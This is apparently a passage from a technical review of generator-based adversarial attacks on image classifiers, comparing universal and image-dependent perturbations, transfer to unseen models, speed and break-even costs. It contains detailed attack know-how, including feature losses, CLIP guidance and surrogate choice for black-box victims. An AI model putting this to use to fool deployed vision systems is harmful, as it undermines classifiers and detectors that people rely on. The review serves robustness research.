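| Generator trained against | Fooling rate on VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-152 |
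|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The two VGG networks have very similar designs, and perturbations transfer between them with little loss of effectiveness. Training against both improved transfer to ResNet-152 by only 2 to 5 points.

*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2021) contradicts the table's suggestion that ResNet-152 is a poor surrogate. In its GAP experiments with a per-pixel budget of 10, patterns made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 70.45% of the time, while patterns made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 only 30.32% of the time.

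### Does a single pattern need a network?

GAP always gives its generator the same noise image, so the trained generator always outputs the same pattern. The attacker can save that pattern and delete the generator. The generator is therefore an indirect way to choose the pattern's 150,528 numbers, and it is useful only if it helps training find better numbers than optimizing them directly would.

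Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, optimized the perturbation directly. Starting from a blank pattern, they averaged the gradient over 32 photographs, updated the pattern and rescaled it to the budget, repeating these three steps 1,000 times. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, reran the original iterative attack. Hashemi and colleagues kept GAP's generator but added a second loss that rewards strong activity in the victim's first layer. All the fooling rates below are for a budget of 10.

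| Attack | Generator? | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack, original figures | No | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Iterative attack, rerun | No | 84.8% | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| GAP | Yes | 83.7% | 80.1% | not reported |
| Direct optimisation | No | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| GAP's generator with a first-layer loss | Yes | 95.7% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

The rerun beats GAP on both VGG networks, so GAP's original lead on them was no larger than the difference between two runs of the competing method. On Inception-v3, however, the rerun reached only 55.1%, far below GAP's 82.7%. The two strongest attacks perform about equally well, and only one of them uses a network to generate perturbations.

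The first-layer loss doesn't explain most of the improvement over GAP either. When Hashemi and colleagues trained the same generator on cross-entropy alone, it fooled VGG-16 on 92.87% of the photographs they used for tuning. When they trained it on the first-layer loss alone, it fooled VGG-16 on 8.52%, about as many as random noise does. Adding the first-layer loss to cross-entropy made a large difference only on VGG-19, where the fooling rate rose from 71.88% to 93.79%. The choice of loss and the care taken in training seem to matter more than whether a network produces the pattern.

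### NAG: many patterns from one network

A generator is more useful when the attacker wants many different patterns, for example to get past a defence that has learned to recognise one of them. NAG's generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern, and its loss has a term that rewards variety. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − q_c)

where q_c is the victim's probability, after the attack, for the label it originally gave. The gradient on that label's score has size q_c, so a photograph at 0.90 counts 90 times as much as one at 0.01.

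For the diversity loss, Mopuri and colleagues generate one pattern for each photograph in a batch and add it. They then shuffle the patterns, so that each photograph gets a second one, and compare the victim's outputs on the two versions:

L_d = −Σ d(f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′))

Here d is the cosine distance between the victim's two lists of probabilities. Both versions use the same photograph, so any difference comes from the patterns. The total loss is L_f + λ · L_d, with λ = 1.

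NAG did better than the iterative attack in 33 of 36 comparisons, most of which tested transfer. Its fooling rate, averaged over 100 patterns, ranged from 77.57% on VGG-16 to 96.44% on CaffeNet when it attacked the same network it was trained against. As the random input moved from one point to another, the pattern changed gradually and fooled the victim about as often.

Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many labels make up 95% of the victim's predictions after the attack. On a small classifier called VGG-F, the count was 257 for NAG and 173 for the iterative attack. The NAG figure averages over ten patterns and goes up if different patterns favour different labels, so it doesn't measure how varied the errors from a single pattern are. Both counts are low, because the validation photographs are spread evenly over 1,000 labels and an accurate classifier would need about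 950 to reach 95%.

Variety comes at a price. On ResNet-50, Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators with different weights on the diversity loss:

| λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

A later review, *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), describes the diversity loss as a way to increase the fooling rate. In this experiment, giving this loss more weight lowered the fooling rate.

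### Training without photographs

All these methods need photographs like the ones the victim was trained on. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, make substitutes for them using only the victim's weights. They start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the victim's score for one label, such as "squirrel monkey". The result, called a class impression, doesn't look like a photograph, but it contains shapes and textures that the victim associates with that label.

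They raise the label's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other labels' scores fall, which gives poorer images. They rotate, crop and add noise to the image during each run so that the impression doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Each run stops at a random confidence between 55% and 99%, to give a mix of easy and hard examples. They make ten impressions for each of 1,000 labels and train a generator on all 10,000, with essentially the same two losses as NAG.

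The patterns fooled six classifiers on an average of 76.4% of real photographs. An earlier attack without data reached 56.6%, the iterative attack with real photographs reached 84.7%, and random noise reached 10.3%. With the patterns, 212 labels covered 95% of VGG-F's predictions, compared with 173 for the iterative attack and 257 for NAG.

Mopuri and colleagues estimate that having no data lowers the fooling rate by about 8 points, the gap between their method and the iterative attack. NAG is a closer comparison because it trains the same kind of generator on real photographs. Its average fooling rate on the same six classifiers is 88.3%, which makes the gap about 12 points. The largest drop is on ResNet-152, from 87.2% to 60.7%. The attacker also needs full access to the victim classifier, first to make the impressions and then to train the generator. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep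 Models* (2021) later applied a similar approach to classifiers of small images.

### What does a generator gain from seeing the image?

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that take the photograph as input. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the results give a rough measure of what the photograph is worth. With a budget of 10:

| Task | Universal pattern | Generator that sees the image |
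|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| Untargeted, VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Untargeted, Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, average of ten labels | 52.0% | 89.1% |

On VGG-16, the generator that saw the photograph did slightly worse than a fixed pattern. The best possible generator of this kind can't do worse on average loss than the best fixed pattern, so training probably fell short of what the network could do, though the table shows fooling rates, which don't follow the loss exactly. On Inception-v3, seeing the photograph helped a great deal, most of all in the targeted attack.

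The same holds for semantic segmentation, where the victim network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. Poursaeed and colleagues tried to make a segmentation network output one fixed label map for every scene. With a budget of 5, a universal pattern made 79.5% of the pixels match that map, slightly below the 80.3% of an earlier iterative method. A generator that took the scene as input reached 87.0%. With a budget of 20, the universal pattern reached 97.2%, which left little room for improvement, and the generator that took the scene as input reached 98.2%. The universal patterns looked like the target label map.

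### Why do the patterns converge?

Poursaeed and colleagues report that their untargeted generators settled on simple patterns that worked for most photographs, even though the generators took each photograph as input and their perturbations carried some of its features. Baluja and Fischer's soccer ball is a more extreme case. They suggest that a pattern near an edge or corner disturbs the victim's other top labels less, which keeps their reranking loss low. That may explain the ball's position, but not why a ball appears. Hayes and Danezis saw a golf-ball texture in their targeted patterns, which they generated with a different loss and no photograph as input.

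Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the victim network responds to a universal pattern as an object in its own right and to the photograph as background noise. They gave VGG-19 a photograph alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, and compared the scores it produced. For a targeted universal pattern, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the pattern and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. For perturbations that PGD computed for a single photograph, the scores for the sum followed those for the photograph more than those for the perturbation. This main analysis uses only one photograph and one target label, "sea lion", but they also found that targeted patterns trained on unrelated photo collections worked almost as well as those trained on ImageNet, which supports their explanation.

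Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using different tests on a ten-class version of ImageNet. They cut targeted universal patterns into patches and found that the patches that worked best alone were those people could most easily recognise as the target. Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, while the success rate of perturbations made for one photograph dropped to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

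This suggests why a generator might settle on a shared pattern. During training, gradients from different photographs update the same weights, so changes that help on every photograph add up across the batch, while changes that help on only one can cancel out. A perturbation tailored to one photograph must also line up with it to within a few pixels, which is hard for a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and enlarges it again, whereas a picture of a soccer ball works almost anywhere. Once the shared pattern fools most of the photographs, tailoring can do little more to improve losses like GAP's and NAG's. It can help more in targeted attacks, where a fixed pattern reached only 52.0% and seeing the photograph helped most.

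This account is partly conjecture, because both studies examined patterns computed by gradient steps, not by generators. Adding the perturbation generated for one photograph to a different photograph would test it directly. If perturbations swapped this way still fool the victim model, the generator has learned a universal pattern.

A generator that uses one pattern for every image also misses much of what an attack can use. Park and colleagues trained new classifiers on images linked to their labels only by perturbations aimed at those labels. Classifiers trained with perturbations made for each image scored 74.5% on ordinary test images, so those perturbations contain a lot of information about the classes. Classifiers trained with universal patterns scored 23.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Perturbations made for individual images also transferred better to other models.

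## How much faster is a trained generator, and what does the speed cost?

A generator that relies on shared patterns gives up some attack strength for speed. It is trained once and then needs one forward pass for each input. An iterative attack needs no training, but it has to compute the victim model's gradients for every input, usually many times. Most papers that report speed give only the time per input.

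### Time per image

Xiao and colleagues timed three attacks on 1,000 images. AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds and FGSM took 0.06 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches each image separately for a small change that fools the victim model, took over three hours. AdvGAN was at least a million times faster than the optimisation attack, but only about six times faster than FGSM.

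*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the speed of GE-AdvGAN++, a successor to GE-AdvGAN, with that of twelve iterative attacks. GE-AdvGAN++ made 2,217.7 images a second, while PGD made 2.6 and FSPS, the slowest, made 0.09. FSPS averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image. GE-AdvGAN++ uses the same kind of averaged gradient, but only during training, which shifts much of the computation to that stage. The paper lists "time-consuming training" as a drawback of the original GE-AdvGAN.

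| Measured by | Attack | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | AdvGAN | under 0.01 ms | not given |
| | FGSM | 0.06 ms | not given |
| | Carlini–Wagner | over 10.8 s | not given |
| Jin and colleagues | GE-AdvGAN++ | 0.45 ms | not given |
| | PGD | 391 ms | not given |
| | FSPS | 10.9 s | not given |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | GAP, photographs | 0.28 ms | Titan Xp |
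| | GAP, street scenes, U-Net generator | 133 ms | Titan Xp |
| | GAP, street scenes, ResNet generator | 336 ms | Titan Xp |

A trained generator is faster mostly because it does less computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a 40-step attack takes about as much as 120 forward passes through the victim. The generator needs only one forward pass through its own network, however large the victim is. That network is also often smaller than the victim. The weights of GE-AdvGAN++'s generator take up 0.33 megabytes, while those of the classifiers in the same experiments take up between 91 and 230 megabytes.

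GAP's times are harder to explain. The street scenes measure 1,024 by 512 pixels, about six times as many as Inception-v3's usual 299 by 299 photographs, but the generators took roughly 500 to 1,200 times as long on them. A larger generator could account for some of this. The 0.28 ms may also be an average over a large batch, or the timer may have stopped before the graphics card finished, a common mistake because programs send work to the card and continue before it is done. Poursaeed and colleagues argue that slow attacks are useless in real time, where the input keeps changing. At 133 ms per scene, their faster segmentation generator could handle about seven frames a second, too few for ordinary video.

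Recent timings on newer hardware mostly cover attacks other than one-pass generators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) used an L40 and an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell to compare iterative attacks with attacks built on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. Its own diffusion attack was 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion attack, but slower than two iterative attacks. On an older V100, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) found that diffusion-based attacks were the slowest of those it timed. A trained network makes an attack fast only if the attacker can run it once, or a few times, per image.

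### When does training pay off?

Training pays off once the time saved on all the images exceeds the time spent on training:

number of images = training time ÷ (iterative time per image − generator time per image)

As an illustration, suppose training takes 10 GPU-hours, the iterative attack takes 0.5 seconds per image and the generator takes 0.005 seconds. Training costs 36,000 seconds and each image saves 0.495, so the attacker breaks even at about 73,000 images. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

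| Change to the example | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 73,000 |
| The generator takes no time at all | 72,000 |
| The iterative attack takes half as long | 147,000 |
| Ten target labels, one generator for each | 727,000 |
| 1,000 target labels, one generator for each | 73 million |

Making the generator faster hardly matters, because it is already a hundred times faster than the iterative attack. The generator's training time and the speed of the iterative attack matter much more, and the iterative attack may well come to need less computation. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) found that much of the computation in iterative attacks is redundant from one step to the next.

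Targeted attacks raise the break-even point most when each label needs its own generator, as in Baluja and Fischer's method. A generator that takes the label as an input avoids most of the extra training. Updates to the victim can also raise the break-even point. If the victim's owner updates it every week and the old generator stops working, the attacker has to attack more than 73,000 images a week to justify retraining.

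Training a generator on ImageNet could plausibly take ten GPU-hours. In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained generators for one pass through 1.2 million photographs. During training, a forward pass for a single image took 44.72 ms on an RTX A6000, or 56.90 ms with their proposed addition. At 44.72 ms per image, the forward passes would take about 15 hours if the images were processed one at a time. Backward passes would add to this, and larger batches would reduce it.

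Counting gradients instead of measuring time gives a similar answer. Training takes about one gradient through the attacked model per image, so one pass through 1.2 million photographs uses as many gradients as a 40-step attack on 30,000 images. The true break-even point is higher than 30,000 images because this count leaves out the generator's own computation.

Training a generator may never save time compared with FGSM. By Xiao and colleagues' timings, AdvGAN is about 0.05 ms faster per image, so an attacker would have to generate 1.2 million images to make up for even one minute of training. An attacker who finds FGSM strong enough has little reason to train a generator, unless the victim's gradients will be unavailable later. For a universal attack, adding a saved pattern to each image is faster than running any generator.

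### Where the strength goes

The amortisation gap has several sources. On the training images, it splits into two parts:

gap = (best attack on each image − best generator of this design) + (best generator of this design − trained generator)

Part of a generator's shortfall comes from limited capacity. A network of a given size can't reproduce every jump in the ideal attack, so it gives some images a weak or badly aimed perturbation. The other part comes from training that stops early or settles on a poor solution. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) prove, under certain assumptions, that these two errors control how far a generator falls short. Their experiments attack classifiers of time series, such as records of electricity use.

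New images can add a third loss, because training fitted the generator's weights to a limited set of images. Comparing the generator's results on training images and new ones would isolate this loss. A larger network would not necessarily reduce it and might increase it.

A fixed budget can also widen the gap. With a small budget, the best move may be towards a low peak of the loss close to the image, while a larger budget may allow the attack to reach a higher peak in another direction. A perturbation made for the larger budget would then point the wrong way when shrunk to fit the smaller one. Jeong and colleagues trained with a budget of 10 and attacked with budgets from 2 to 16. Average success against unfamiliar ImageNet classifiers rose with the attack budget, from 3.3% to 62.9%. The generator still works at other budgets, but without separate generators trained for each one, we can't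 tell how much the mismatch weakens the attack.

Shared patterns are a likely reason for some of GAP's failures. With a budget of 10, its image-dependent generator reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 17.7%. The accuracy was 30.0% with a budget of 7 and 10.6% with a budget of 13. Inception-v3's accuracy was only 1.7% with a budget of 10. Poursaeed and colleagues ran no iterative attack on the same task, so these figures don't directly measure the gap between the generator and an iterative attack. But VGG-16 was undefended, and the generator did slightly worse on it than a single fixed pattern, which suggests that a better attack was available.

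### Generators against iterative attacks on the same victim

*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) compares a trained generator with PGD. The generator reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 6.08%, and PGD reduced it to 1.32%. Both attacks fooled the classifier on nearly all images, but it classified more than four times as many correctly under the generator's attack. Generators had little effect on classifiers trained to resist PGD.

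Xiao and colleagues found the reverse on the public version of Mądry's hardened MNIST classifier:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% |
| PGD | 93.66% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% |

AdvGAN can't have beaten the best possible attack on each digit, so the iterative attacks must have fallen short of that best attack. More random restarts would probably have helped, as they did on the companion classifier from the same contest. A generator may also have a real advantage on some classifiers. If the gradient at a digit is close to zero, it gives an iterative attack little guidance, while a generator can apply what it learned from other digits.

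These two tests gave opposite results, and the earlier test on detectors of AI-made images found almost no gap, so no single figure describes how amortisation affects an attack's strength. The evidence is especially thin for defended victims. Both tests above predate AutoAttack, now a standard test of robustness. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

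### Why a failed generator proves little

A classifier's accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack the budget allows:

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a given attack

A generator that succeeds has found real mistakes, but a failure could mean either that the classifier is robust or that the generator is too small, badly trained or trained on the wrong images. Wang and Yu's formulas also distinguish the risk under a generator from the risk under a separate attack on each image, and the first can be low while the second is high.

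In their training runs, a classifier and a generator updated together could reach a point where the generator seemed unable to improve. Running more gradient steps on the generator alone then made it stronger, so a researcher who had stopped earlier would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

Even strong iterative attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts on a CIFAR-10 defence called AT-HE, which kept 61.72% accuracy. Changing only the loss that PGD maximises lowered this to 55.27%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.74%. On a hardened ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 42.61% under PGD and 32.65% under AutoAttack. Since PGD with 2,000 steps per image can overestimate robust accuracy by eight or ten points, surviving one pass through a generator is much weaker evidence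 of robustness, especially if the generator was trained on an earlier version of the classifier.

### Between one pass and many steps

Several designs give up some of a generator's speed, or some of its independence from the victim, for a stronger attack. They differ in what they need from the victim on each new input:

| Design | Victim computation for each new input |
|---|---|
| Generator, run once or repeatedly | None |
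| Gradient predictor | One forward pass |
| Generator refined by k gradient steps | k forward and k backward passes |
| Learned optimiser | A forward and a backward pass at every step |

Baronov and colleagues run the same generator T times. Each pass takes the series altered by the previous passes and changes each value by at most ε/T, so the total change stays within the budget ε. To save memory in training, they compute gradients through only the last few passes. The generator can adjust to its own earlier changes, but it gets no new information from the victim model, so it can't detect whether the attack has worked.

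Baronov and colleagues also train a generator to imitate an iterative attack. They run the iterative attack once on every training series, store the perturbations, and train the generator on them without computing any more victim gradients. This suits an attacker who can compute gradients only for a limited time. But where two very different perturbations work equally well, the generator can learn to produce an average of the two that doesn't work. Overall, they report attack quality comparable to strong iterative baselines in less time per input.

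*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that runs the victim's forward pass but skips the backward pass. Instead of computing the gradient at the input, the attack predicts it with a linear regression on the activations in the victim's layers. The method recovers much of FGSM's strength and makes about 6.3 times as many adversarial examples in the same time. FGSM is itself a weak attack, so the speedup is mainly useful where volume matters more than strength.

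### Learned optimisers

Yang and colleagues learn the update rule instead of the perturbation. In PGD, the rule is to move by the sign of the gradient. In their method, a small recurrent network m, which carries a memory h from step to step, chooses the direction:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · gᵗ), where (gᵗ, hᵗ⁺¹) = m(∇ᵗ, hᵗ)

Here ∇ᵗ is the victim's gradient at the current image. The same network handles every pixel value separately, so it has few weights and works on images of any size. Training rewards a high loss for the victim at every step and penalises directions far from the PGD rule, which keeps the network close to a method that already works. The projection Π blocks the training gradient wherever a value has gone past the budget, so Yang and colleagues compute that gradient as if the projection changed nothing.

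Training uses four defences together to make the rule work on unfamiliar ones. Each round updates the network on three of them in a way that should also help on the fourth. In tests on 12 CIFAR-10 defences, including the four from training, the network lowered each one's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.40 points more than AutoAttack did, using 2,000 forward passes per image instead of 7,400. Without further training, it also matched or very slightly beat AutoAttack on two ImageNet classifiers.

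This takes less computation than AutoAttack but far more than a generator. The study doesn't show how well a generator would have done. Its baseline named after Baluja and Fischer's method left four defences with 0.6 to 0.9 points more accuracy than PGD did, but Yang and colleagues fed that network the victim's gradient at every step, so it wasn't a one-pass attack.

### Refining a generator's output

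An attacker can also start from the generator's output and run a few PGD steps. In the earlier example, the victim's score is 0.1 − (x − 0.5)² and the budget is 0.2. If a generator moves the input 0.38 by only −0.1, to 0.28, the score is still positive at 0.05. One gradient step can use the rest of the budget to reach 0.18, where the score is just below zero and the label flips.

Refining a generator's output with gradient steps can strengthen a weak perturbation, but it may not help if the generator moved the input to the wrong place. For example, if the generator moves an input from 0.7 down to 0.5, where the slope is zero, gradient steps can't move it any further, even though moving it up to 0.9 would have flipped the label.

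Yang and colleagues' results suggest that better starting points strengthen an attack. One of their baselines, ODI, begins each restart by moving the image to push the victim's outputs in a random direction, which makes the starting points more varied. With the same number of steps and restarts, ODI lowered the accuracy of the 12 defences by 0.40 to 2.38 points more than PGD with ordinary random starts. Adding the learned update rule to ODI lowered accuracy by only another 0.05 to 0.18 points. On average, the better starts reduced accuracy about eleven times as much as the learned rule did. ODI's starts aren't learned, and a generator might supply better or worse ones. A fair test would give both methods the same number of victim gradients and include the computation used to train the generator.

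## Why can a generator fool models it was not trained against?

An attacker who can't get the victim's gradients has to build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. Attacks from trained generators often transfer much better than attacks computed for one image at a time. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) gives a common explanation, that an attack learned from a single image tends to work only on the model it was built on.

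Part of the surrogate's gradient on any one photograph reflects weaknesses that other classifiers share, and part reflects quirks of the surrogate's own training. An iterative attack follows both parts. A generator uses the same weights to attack every training photograph, so it has little capacity to fit the quirks specific to each one.

Suppose a small change to the generator's weights raises the surrogate's loss by 1 on every photograph, for a reason that other models share. The change also raises or lowers the loss by 3, at random for each photograph, for reasons peculiar to the surrogate. On a single photograph, the random effect is larger. Over 10,000 photographs, the random effects mostly cancel, typically leaving about 300, while the shared effect adds up to 10,000, so training follows the shared effect.

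Training on many photographs only discourages the generator from exploiting quirks of the surrogate that vary from photograph to photograph. If the surrogate is overly sensitive to some texture wherever it appears, and other classifiers aren't, training on more photographs reinforces the generator's reliance on that texture.

### The same loss with and without a generator

The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*. Nakka and Salzmann (2021) maximised the same loss both by running ten steps of PGD on each image and by training a generator on ImageNet. Both methods had a budget of 10, and the scores are fooling rates.

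| Surrogate | PGD, on the surrogate | Generator, on the surrogate | PGD, on four other models | Generator, on four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 99.3% | 41.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 43.4% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 94.1% | 99.5% | 37.7% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 55.7% | 94.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 99.7% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 83.0% |
| Average | 98.2% | 99.6% | 41.8% | 86.8% |

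The generator and PGD did about equally well on the surrogate, but the generator fooled unfamiliar models twice as often. Both used the same loss, so the loss can't explain the difference. GAP's generator, which Nakka and Salzmann trained with a weaker loss on the surrogate's output scores, fooled the same unfamiliar models 73.5% of the time. That was 32 points higher than PGD with the stronger loss, and using the stronger loss to train the generator added another 13 points.

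The size of the gap depends on which attack the generator is compared with, though. Plain PGD has poor transfer, and this test used none of the methods that improve it, such as averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. A benchmark from 2026 gives a fairer comparison.

### Evidence against the explanation

The earliest generators also trained on many images, but their attacks transferred badly to other models. Baluja and Fischer's network made attacks for one digit classifier, and most of them failed on others, even on one that differed only in its starting weights. AdvGAN rarely fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier when Xiao and colleagues trained it against a fixed copy of that classifier.

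Baluja and Fischer's network and AdvGAN may have transferred poorly because of their training objectives. Baluja and Fischer penalised every change to the image and required only a modest lead for the chosen label. AdvGAN's fooling loss drops to zero as soon as the chosen label is ahead. A perturbation that barely fools one model can easily fail on another. Dong and colleagues' version of Baluja and Fischer's network, which had a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and a simpler fooling loss, transferred well.

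Universal perturbations are harder to reconcile with the explanation. A single pattern has even less room for quirks than a generator does, so it should transfer best, but Park and colleagues found that perturbations made for individual images transferred better. Possibly a single pattern is too restricted to be strong against any model, and attacks transfer best when they train on many images but can still adapt to each. That is plausible, but it was not part of the original explanation.

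Another possible explanation is the network's design. An encoder-decoder may tend to produce smooth, repeating textures whatever it trains on, and such textures may transfer well for reasons unrelated to averaging. When Nakka and Salzmann varied the size of the training set, fooling rates levelled off at around 5,000 photographs. This is compatible with averaging, since most quirks would have cancelled out by then, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the network's design. Training the same generator on one photograph, and testing it on that photograph, would help to separate the two explanations.

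### Disturbing the middle of the surrogate

The loss that Nakka and Salzmann used is a feature loss. Their attack, usually called LTP, ignores the surrogate's labels and tries to change what one of its intermediate layers computes:

maximise ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the altered image after clipping to the budget, and f_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ. The double bars mean adding up the squared differences over every position and channel. If a layer outputs (2, 0, 1) for the original and (0, 3, 1) for the altered image, the loss is 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. The attacker needs no labels, and the loss doesn't go flat once the surrogate's prediction has changed, so training keeps pushing the two outputs apart.

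Nakka and Salzmann argue for training the generator to disturb the surrogate model's middle layers. Early layers respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them takes larger perturbations. The last layers respond to whole objects, in ways that depend on the model and its task. The middle layers contain filters for textures, which look much alike in different networks. To find the best layer, they trained generators against about five layers in each surrogate. The best layers included the first layer of the fourth convolutional block in VGG-16 and the third of four main stages in ResNet-152.

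The same layer worked best against almost every victim model, so an attacker could plausibly choose it by testing on other models. The paper compares layers on the same five classifiers used for its main results, which may slightly overstate the method's performance. It also states that the chosen layers are not guaranteed to be optimal.

They also measured how similarly two networks represent the same images, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The chosen layers of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.75, and those of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.76. But in the second pair, the deepest layers they sampled scored 0.74 and the shallowest scored 0.69, so similarity alone doesn't explain why the middle layers work best.

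LTP fooled unfamiliar models 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for CDA, a generator trained with a relativistic loss, which compares the surrogate's output scores on the original and altered images. Transfer varied by target, and a generator trained against VGG-16 fooled DenseNet-121 84.7% of the time but Inception-v3 only 46.6%. With a perturbation budget of 16, generators trained against image classifiers also disrupted object detectors, which locate and label objects. The detectors' average precision fell from 62.7 to 9.3, compared with a fall to 14.5 for GAP.

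The attack failed against classifiers adversarially trained with PGD. Even with a perturbation budget of 16, it raised the error rate of one such model by 3.3 points, compared with 5.8 for GAP. This would be expected if ordinary classifiers share a weakness to certain textures that adversarial training removes. The explanation that models share features therefore applies only to ordinarily trained models.

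A feature loss can also help without a generator. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) fine-tunes a finished adversarial example to disturb a chosen layer more, which improved transfer to other models. But a loss over a whole layer may use that layer poorly. Nakka and Alahi (2025) observe in *NAT* that such losses often concentrate on a few neurons that represent similar concepts.

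### Guidance from CLIP

GAMA adds a second model, CLIP, to the training signal. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and OpenAI trained it on about 400 million captioned images. Each encoder outputs a list of numbers (512 in the version GAMA uses), and CLIP's training brings the lists for an image and its caption close together.

Aich and colleagues wanted an attack for scenes with several objects. Before training, they write a caption for every pair of objects that occur together in the data, such as a cat and a dog. For each training photograph they draw a random batch of captions and keep the one that CLIP rates least similar to the photograph. A picture of a sofa and a bottle might get "car and bicycle". Call the surrogate's features z for the original image and ẑ for the altered one. The generator then minimises the sum of three losses:

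- The surrogate loss is the cosine similarity between z and ẑ, which is 1 when they point the same way.
- The image loss is minus the squared distance between ẑ and CLIP's encoding of the original photograph, so training pushes them apart.
- The text loss is the squared distance between ẑ and the encoding of the mismatched caption, plus a penalty if ẑ is closer to z than a set margin.

GAMA trained generators on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and attacked six ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10. The classifiers' average accuracy fell from 73.8% to between 19.6% and 26.1%, depending on the surrogate. The next best attack left it at between 35.8% and 36.7%. GAMA's advantage was less consistent when the generators were trained on MS-COCO. It reduced accuracy much further with a DenseNet-169 surrogate (12.0% against 29.5%), but LTP reduced it further with VGG-19 (17.1% against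 19.8%).

It is not obvious why the CLIP terms should work. CLIP encodes only the original photograph and the captions, never the altered image, so no gradient passes through it. The losses compare CLIP's embeddings with features from a surrogate that was not trained to match them. The two vectors have the same length, but a given position in one has no particular relation to the same position in the other. Moving the surrogate's features closer to a caption's embedding may therefore have little to do with what the caption describes. Aich and colleagues found that each added loss made the attack stronger, but testing whether the meaning of CLIP's embeddings matters would require a control that replaces them with random vectors.

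Later results suggest that CLIP has a small effect, at least on ImageNet. Jeong and colleagues trained six kinds of generator on ImageNet photographs, mostly with a VGG-16 surrogate, and tested them on 21 classifiers not used in training. GAMA, which adds a contrastive loss based on CLIP, reduced accuracy to 44.6%. BIA, which uses the same cosine loss between surrogate features but not CLIP, reduced it to 45.2%. PDCL-Attack (2024) also adds a contrastive loss based on CLIP, with text prompts that require the training images' labels, and reduced accuracy to 42.8%. FACL-Attack, which manipulates frequency patterns and doesn't use CLIP, reduced it the most, to 42.0%.

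In *A Generative Adversarial Approach to Adversarial Attacks*, Soor, Pramanick and colleagues (2025) also use CLIP, but they aim to make the perturbations less visible. They point out that GAMA's perturbations spread over the whole image and are often visible. Their generator has one encoder and two decoders, one that outputs the perturbation and one that outputs a saliency map, which marks the regions most important to the classification. One loss keeps the marked area small, another keeps the altered image close to the original, and a contrastive loss pulls the altered image's features towards a mismatched caption, as in GAMA. They report attacks that are comparable to or better than existing ones and harder to see. Their results can't be compared directly with those at a budget of 10, because they cap the perturbation at 0.1, which would be about 25 levels out of 255 if pixels run from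 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues' dSVA (2025) changes the surrogate. It trains the generator to disturb the combined features of two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Both transformers learned from unlabeled images, so their features may be less tied to one list of classes. A transformer surrogate might also help against transformer victims, which generators trained on convolutional networks have more trouble fooling.

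### What fades inside the generator

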